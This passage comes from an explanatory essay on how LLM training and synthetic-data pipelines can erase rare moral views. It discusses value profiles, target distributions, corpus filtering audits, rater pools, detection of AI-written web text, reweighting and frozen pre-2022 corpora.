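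To narrow the difference, the team estimated how often people appeal to each value on each topic. For every human judgment of a dilemma, they sampled a profile of a few values from those frequencies and asked the model to judge the case with that profile in mind. The profiles contain no verdicts. The table compares the results with those of a panel of several models, which did best among the methods without profiles.

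| Measure | Panel of models | With profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the share judging the behaviour acceptable | 22 points | 8 points |
| The same, where people disagreed most | 31 points | 5 points |
| The same, on 300 new dilemmas | 24 points | 11 points |

The ten values that models relied on most fell to 51% of mentions. The gap shrank by a little over half on the new dilemmas, which are the fairer test because the team had built the value list and frequencies from the original ones.

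A wider mix of values does not ensure a wider mix of positions, though, because the same value can support opposite conclusions. In one dilemma about refusing to pay for a brother's graduate school, one commenter sides with the writer because of his obligation to his own children, and another sides against him because family comes first. The verdicts in this study also had only two options. Developers could use such profiles to write the next model's training data, which would build the variety into its weights, but Russo and colleagues tested the profiles only in prompts.

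### Who decides the shares

All of these methods need someone to choose the target distribution. Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify it and leave the question of how to choose it to future work. Critics can fairly object that this lets a company decide how often millions of people encounter a particular moral view.

Defenders can reply that ordinary training also sets each view's share, but less visibly. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) cites a proof that standard RLHF combines raters' preferences as a Borda count would. This voting rule scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it, and it can underweight minorities. She argues that an explicit procedure is better because people can inspect, debate and change it.

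Her own system still leaves much discretion. It learns a small reward model for each person, has a jury of these models rank candidate answers, and picks a winner by vote. In tests with simulated annotators from different centuries, the jury's membership and the voting rule could each change the outcome substantially. The vote also produces a single winner for each question, so a position with 1% support would lose every time. Explicit aggregation makes the choice of whose views count easier to contest, but it does not guarantee rare views any share.

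A fixed target that protects a view over many generations also holds back changes in moral opinion. Freedman imagines an AI built in 1956 and aligned to the values of that time, which people today would find repressive. She proposes surveying new people regularly and fitting only their weights on a fixed set of underlying reward functions. This requires far fewer resources than retraining, but functions learned from an earlier population may be unable to express a moral concern that nobody held then. Developers using self-training would have to date and revise the target as they would a collection of human texts.

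### Whether a view should get its population share

Matching the public's distribution of views helps developers answer the charge that they are imposing their own opinions, but it assumes that a view should appear as often as people hold it. Harmful opinions would then also appear in proportion to their popularity, as Sorensen and colleagues warned in their roadmap, and a correct view that only 1% of people hold so far would rarely appear.

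Mathematically, the target does not have to match population shares. A developer could guarantee every position on the list at least 5%, give them all equal shares, or use survey results only for disagreements it considers reasonable. These choices are openly not neutral, but using a survey also requires judgment, because someone has to pick the survey and decide which questions count as contested. In stance-distribution matching, a judge model decides for each prompt whether the question is contested.

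Proportional answers can also serve individual users badly. Someone who asks once whether eating animals is wrong would have a one in a hundred chance of getting the starvation position, with no hint that other people disagree. A reply that sets out several positions avoids this. Russo and colleagues tried a version of their method that merges several value profiles into one answer. A hundred participants rated these answers as more pluralistic than the baseline answers but preferred them in only 51.6% of comparisons.

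Developers could have a model describe the range of views in its replies to users, and match only the synthetic data for its successor to a target distribution. The target would then determine what later models learn to express, and no user would receive a randomly chosen moral opinion.

### Steerability and the views left off the list

A model that meets its target by default may still be unable to argue for each position when asked. Dierking and colleagues say their theory does not guarantee steerability, and they did not measure it in the two runs with a target. A target might help preserve steerability, because their one-sided training removed the opposing view from the model's default answers before steerability collapsed, and a target would keep that view in use. But a model can meet the pooled target while practising a view only on certain questions, and a view with a target of 1%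 gets little practice anywhere. Dierking and colleagues suggest also training the model to recognize which answer expresses which view. That training restored steerability in the earlier experiments, but no one has tested it in combination with a target. Until someone does, developers should measure both steerability and how closely the model's default answers match the target.

A list of positions also omits any that its makers did not think of. Stance-distribution matching uses a two-ended scale. On a scale from "never wrong" to "always wrong", the starvation position falls at the same point as the view of a vegan who would make an exception for someone starving, so a target cannot protect the two separately. Dynamic Moral Profiling uses a fixed list too, of 60 values condensed from 3,783 expressions in the reasons given by models and by members of a single English-speaking forum.

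Longer lists of positions omit fewer views but need more data, since each added position has a smaller share and a noisier estimate. If the target includes a small "other" category, the model would fill it with whatever text most easily falls outside the list, which may not be a moral position at all. People would have to read a sample of those answers and decide which belong on the list. New human writing could also reveal missing positions, if it contains them.

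## Whose moral views human-written data contains

Human-written data contains the views of people whose writing a developer collected and kept. Mixing it into every generation's training data pulls a model back towards the views in that collection, which can differ greatly from the views of people in general.

Suppose that 10% of people hold the starvation position but seldom write about it, so it appears in only 1% of human texts about eating animals. A model trained only on those texts, with no selection against the position, would express it 1% of the time. With 50% human data and a retention factor of 0.8, the formula for human-data anchoring keeps the position at 83% of its original 1% level in the training data. That is about 0.8%, a twelfth of its share among people. A developer who compared the model only with its corpus would think the anchor was working well, because most of the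 1% remained.

### What a web corpus includes

Much of the text used in pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million of its pages and estimated the mix of languages in August 2026. About 36% of pages were only in English, 25% combined English with another language, and 37% had no English. English appears on about three-fifths of the pages, although most people in the world do not speak it. Vanmassenhove cites an estimate that about 95% of the world's languages are dying out in digital use.

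Developers then filter the pages. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 mostly English pretraining corpora for African American Language, the variety of English that many African Americans speak. A classifier found it in between 0.0009% and 0.18% of documents. The lowest figure came from FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, and the highest from RedPajama-v2, which filters relatively little. These figures may be too high, because native speakers who checked a sample from C4, one of the corpora, found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts the classifier had picked out. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names.

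C4 exists in two versions, with and without a block list that removes pages containing certain words, so the list's effect can be calculated. The list cut the number of documents in African American English by 37%, from about 447,000 to 281,000, but cut the whole corpus by only 8%. The dialect's share therefore fell to about 68% of its earlier level before any model had trained on the text, which is a retention factor of 0.68 in the terms used for self-training. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters and found that most were more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than African American English.

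*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted the people named in the pages. Before filtering, two-thirds were Western men. One widely used word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. The filters that removed the most text compared each page with a trusted source, and the strictest of these removed 45% of the mentions of Western men and 33% of those of Western women. These figures are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that filtering affects women most.

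That filter's standard appears to be OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted at least three times. The developers of GPT-3 used a similar classifier, trained on Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, to discard pages that looked too different from those sources. The tastes of Reddit voters and Wikipedia editors can thus determine which pages by other people reach a model.

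Researchers often know little about who those users are. Russo and colleagues used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where only a limited number of commenters had stated their age and gender. They inferred profiles for the rest from the other forums where each person had posted.

Neither audit of filters measured opinions. People who speak the same dialect do not all hold the same moral views, and a page that names a woman may have a male author. But the audits show that filters can change a group's share of the data as much as several generations of mild selection would. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for most current models because developers now seldom publish their filters, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found in a survey of 55 technical reports.

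### Models compared with surveyed populations

Researchers can measure how far a finished model's answers are from a population's by comparing them with opinion surveys. Santurkar and others did this for the US public in 2023. Most early comparisons asked questions in English, and they tended to find that models' answers reflected the values of WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic).

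Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, tested whether asking in other languages helps. They used questions from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, which interview people in many countries. Each question asks how justifiable an action is, such as cheating on taxes or having an abortion, on a scale from 1 to 10. They put the questions to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ten times in each survey language and averaged the answers. They then weighted the languages by how many interviews in each country had used them.

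The model gave different answers in different languages, but it matched the surveys best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Its answers understated the differences between WEIRD and other countries, while differences within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery almost without exception, more strictly than people do. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, its answers clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, though, they varied more between countries than people's answers did.

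The evidence that differences between countries shrink is stronger than the evidence about which way the model leans. Vicario and colleagues interpret a negative gap between model and survey as stricter judgment on abortion and divorce, but as more lenient judgment on the death penalty and suicide. Part of the shrinkage comes from the study's design, which gives identical model scores to any two countries that held all their interviews in the same language. The averages don't show how the model handles rare views, and Vicario and colleagues tested only one older model, so newer ones may differ.

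The survey comparison cannot separate the effect of the corpus from that of later training. Russo and colleagues note that developers train models extensively on Reddit text, yet they found that models used a narrower range of moral values than people on a Reddit forum did. Nine of the ten values that models mentioned most were also among people's top ten, but models relied more heavily on the common values. People mentioned inclusivity 41% more often than models did. If the forum's text was in the training data, this suggests that some of the narrowing happened afterwards.

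### Who rates the answers

Preference training adds the judgments of a much smaller group of people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through an online platform. Each person rated five model answers to questions about gender on five scales, including toxicity and emotional awareness. On average, three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did.

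The team then used DPO to fine-tune seven models separately on the feedback of different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. The raters' identity therefore had a small effect. People in the same group also disagreed considerably. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44. Balancing a panel by gender or politics therefore doesn't guarantee that it covers the range of positions.

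How raters' disagreements were handled had a larger effect. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.24 on the study's scale, while training on the majority's verdict lowered it by 0.16. Keeping only answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.04, though this left perhaps 260 of the 1,761 answers to learn from. Averaging the ratings lowered it by 0.23 despite leaving one label per answer, so the amount of data does not explain the whole pattern. Ali and colleagues conclude that majority votes suppress minority perspectives. Their test is indirect, since another model scored toxicity, and less toxic answers do not necessarily express more moral positions. Their sample also had too few conservatives and older people.

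### What the raters can choose from

A varied panel does not help much if its members choose among similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models with 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday requests, such as travel advice, participants chose between an ordinary model answer and three others that the researchers had selected to express opposing values or a balance between them.

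The comparison used two dimensions derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to self-expression. In every country, participants' choices were spread across both dimensions. The models' English answers were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of participants fell within the range of the models' scores. Raising the sampling temperature did not steadily widen the models' range of values.

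The narrow range of values in models' answers limits what developers can learn from raters. Preference datasets usually offer at most four candidate answers, and sets of four from the same model included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues tried to teach models each set of values with four common methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO. All four worked poorly, even with the original answers from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values with demographically balanced annotators. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, but those models mostly shared the same leanings.

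The starvation position shows how much information this can lose. Suppose a model expresses it in 1% of its answers and 10% of raters hold it. About 3.9% of four-answer sets would include it. Even if its supporters always chose it when they could, it would get only about 0.4% of all choices. In the other 96% of sets, those raters would have to pick an answer they disagreed with, and the dataset would record that as their preference.

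As a simple remedy, Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60% and with a survival-oriented answer to 53%. Answers written this way by a single model worked much better for teaching models different values than ordinary samples from 21 models. The method relies on steerability, because raters cannot choose a position the model is unable to write. It also covers two very broad dimensions, and the starvation position does not fit neatly on either.

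The Community Alignment dataset, built with this technique, has about 233,000 comparisons from the same five countries. At least ten people rated each of some 2,600 sets of answers, so developers can see where raters disagree. A group of ten raters has a 65% chance of including someone with a view that 10% of people hold, but only a 10% chance of including someone with a view that 1% hold.

### Machine-written text in the human data

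Anchoring models to human data also assumes that the data counted as human is still written by people. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector on pages sampled from the Internet Archive and estimated that about 35% of newly published websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) instead sampled English-language pages of any age from Common Crawl. Visokay and colleagues covered all languages and corrected their estimates for detector errors.

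| Team | Pages | Date | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published sites | Mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Pew Research Center | English-language pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages | August 2026 | About 24% |
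| Visokay and colleagues | English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | No English | August 2026 | 17% |

The two estimates of the share of English pages of any age that are AI-written differ by a factor of three, although both teams used Common Crawl and the same open detector. Pew counted the pages that the detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector, left out very short pages and adjusted for missed and false detections. These choices may explain some of the gap. Pew's higher figure for recent pages comes from a selective sample, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. The corrected estimates are also imperfect, since they put the share as high as 4.9% in one part of the web in 2019, before chatbots were common. The upward trend is much more certain than the level. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share has grown by about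 eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

If models wrote a third of a supposedly human corpus and express a view half as often as people do, the view appears in that corpus at about 83% of its rate in the human texts. Developers who assumed the corpus was all human would not know about the 17% drop.

Text that these measurements count as machine-written can still express a person's view, because it includes text that people wrote and a language model revised. Someone with an unusual position may ask a chatbot only to correct the grammar, but others may accept the chatbot's default version, as many users do in the model by Castro and colleagues. Nobody has measured how often real authors let a chatbot soften a moral claim.

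Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written sites were 33% more alike in meaning than other sites, and they suggest that the range of acceptable opinion online may be narrowing. They measured similarity with embeddings, so the result is weak evidence about stance. The average similarities were low, 0.070 against 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical, so most pages in both groups had little in common. Pages that sell similar products could produce the same result without any change in moral opinion.

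The remaining human text is unevenly spread. About 6% of pages on .gov and .edu domains had AI text, compared with 29.5% on .com. Nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text came from the least-linked sites, which include small businesses, local organizations and personal pages. A developer could get purer human text by favouring university and government sites, but personal pages seem more likely to include someone arguing that it is wrong to eat an animal even to survive.

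### Why filtering out machine text is hard

Detectors make more errors on some kinds of text than on others. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI-written texts in a non-English benchmark. If developers used this detector to filter non-English pages, 17% of which contain AI text, about 15% of the remaining pages would contain AI text.

Short texts are harder still, and people often state moral views in comments of a sentence or two. Dolezal and colleagues left out pages whose longest paragraph had fewer than 100 words, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. Their estimates are therefore weak evidence about comment threads.

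Detectors that mistake human text for machine text can do more damage to rare views than detectors that miss machine text. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2026) argues that automatic detection may remove authentic but uncommon language, including words that a community has reclaimed, while keeping machine text that sounds conventional. The paper does not measure how often this happens. A detector that treats unusual phrasing as a sign of human writing would have the opposite effect, so developers would need to test their detectors on texts by the groups they want to keep.

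Even a careful investigation may not settle who wrote a text, and a developer filtering billions of pages cannot investigate each one. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denied using AI, and there was no conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

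### Reweighting

Developers can give some human texts more weight in training so that the corpus better matches a population's views. To raise the starvation position from 1% of texts to 10%, the share of people who hold it, they would need to count each text expressing it 11 times as heavily as the others. This requires a survey to establish the 10% and a label for every text.

With the 2% labelling error rate from the earlier example of a judge model, two out of every three texts that get the extra weight would not express the position it is meant for. Weighting by author group avoids the need to label positions, but developers rarely know who wrote a web page, and Ali and colleagues' raters disagreed too much within groups for group membership to indicate a person's position.

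Reweighting also cannot add a view that nobody wrote down, and when only a few texts express a view, it magnifies their peculiarities. In a fine-tuning set with 100 human texts about eating animals, on average only one would express the position. Counting it 11 times would teach the model one author's argument and phrasing.

### Targeted collection

Asking people directly works better than collecting web texts when those who hold a view seldom write about it. If 10% of people hold the starvation position, answers from 29 randomly chosen people have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Because only 1% of web texts express it, it would take 299 of them to have the same chance.

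Commissioning human-written text is too expensive for whole pretraining corpora. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people to write the training text, even at conservative wages, would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. They worry that communities with little text and little money will fill the gap with synthetic data and so narrow their own language further. Commissioning answers is more practical for fine-tuning sets, which are far smaller and influence a model's stances most directly.

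The way answers are collected also affects whose views they contain. People who join online panels may differ from those who do not, and paid writers may use chatbots to write their answers. Translating the questions can help include people who do not speak English, and Zhang and colleagues used professional translators for their survey. Developers could also cover rare positions by approaching groups known to hold them, but they would then need to weight the answers to represent a population.

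### Frozen older corpora

Using text collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is the easiest way to avoid chatbot output, since a text's date is usually better evidence of human authorship than an AI-text detector's result. Common Crawl has archived web pages since 2008. Older multilingual text is less reliably human-written, because machine translation was common long before chatbots. Vanmassenhove cites research showing that a substantial part of the multilingual web is machine-translated.

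A frozen corpus also preserves the gaps in who was writing when it was collected. It would keep all the shortfalls that Deas and colleagues measured, and adding synthetic text later could not correct them.

Anchoring to an old corpus also fixes moral opinion at one date. Suppose 1% of human texts in a corpus from 2022 express the starvation position, and by 2042 the position has spread to 10% of new human texts. If developers anchor every generation to the old corpus and models write the rest, the training data stay at 1%, even with no selection against the position. If half of the human data is old and half is new, the level rises to 5.5%. Jarvis and colleagues call this kind of problem value lock, in which outdated views persist while new terms, norms and movements have difficulty entering the data.

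Training only on recent text would better reflect current moral views, but it would include more machine-written text and allow a passing change in opinion to displace older views. As a compromise, developers could keep the old corpus, label each text with its date, and add a smaller set of new human texts from known authors every year. They could then give the new texts more weight only on questions where surveys show that opinion has moved. The yearly set would cost money, and someone would have to decide which shifts in opinion are lasting enough to act on.
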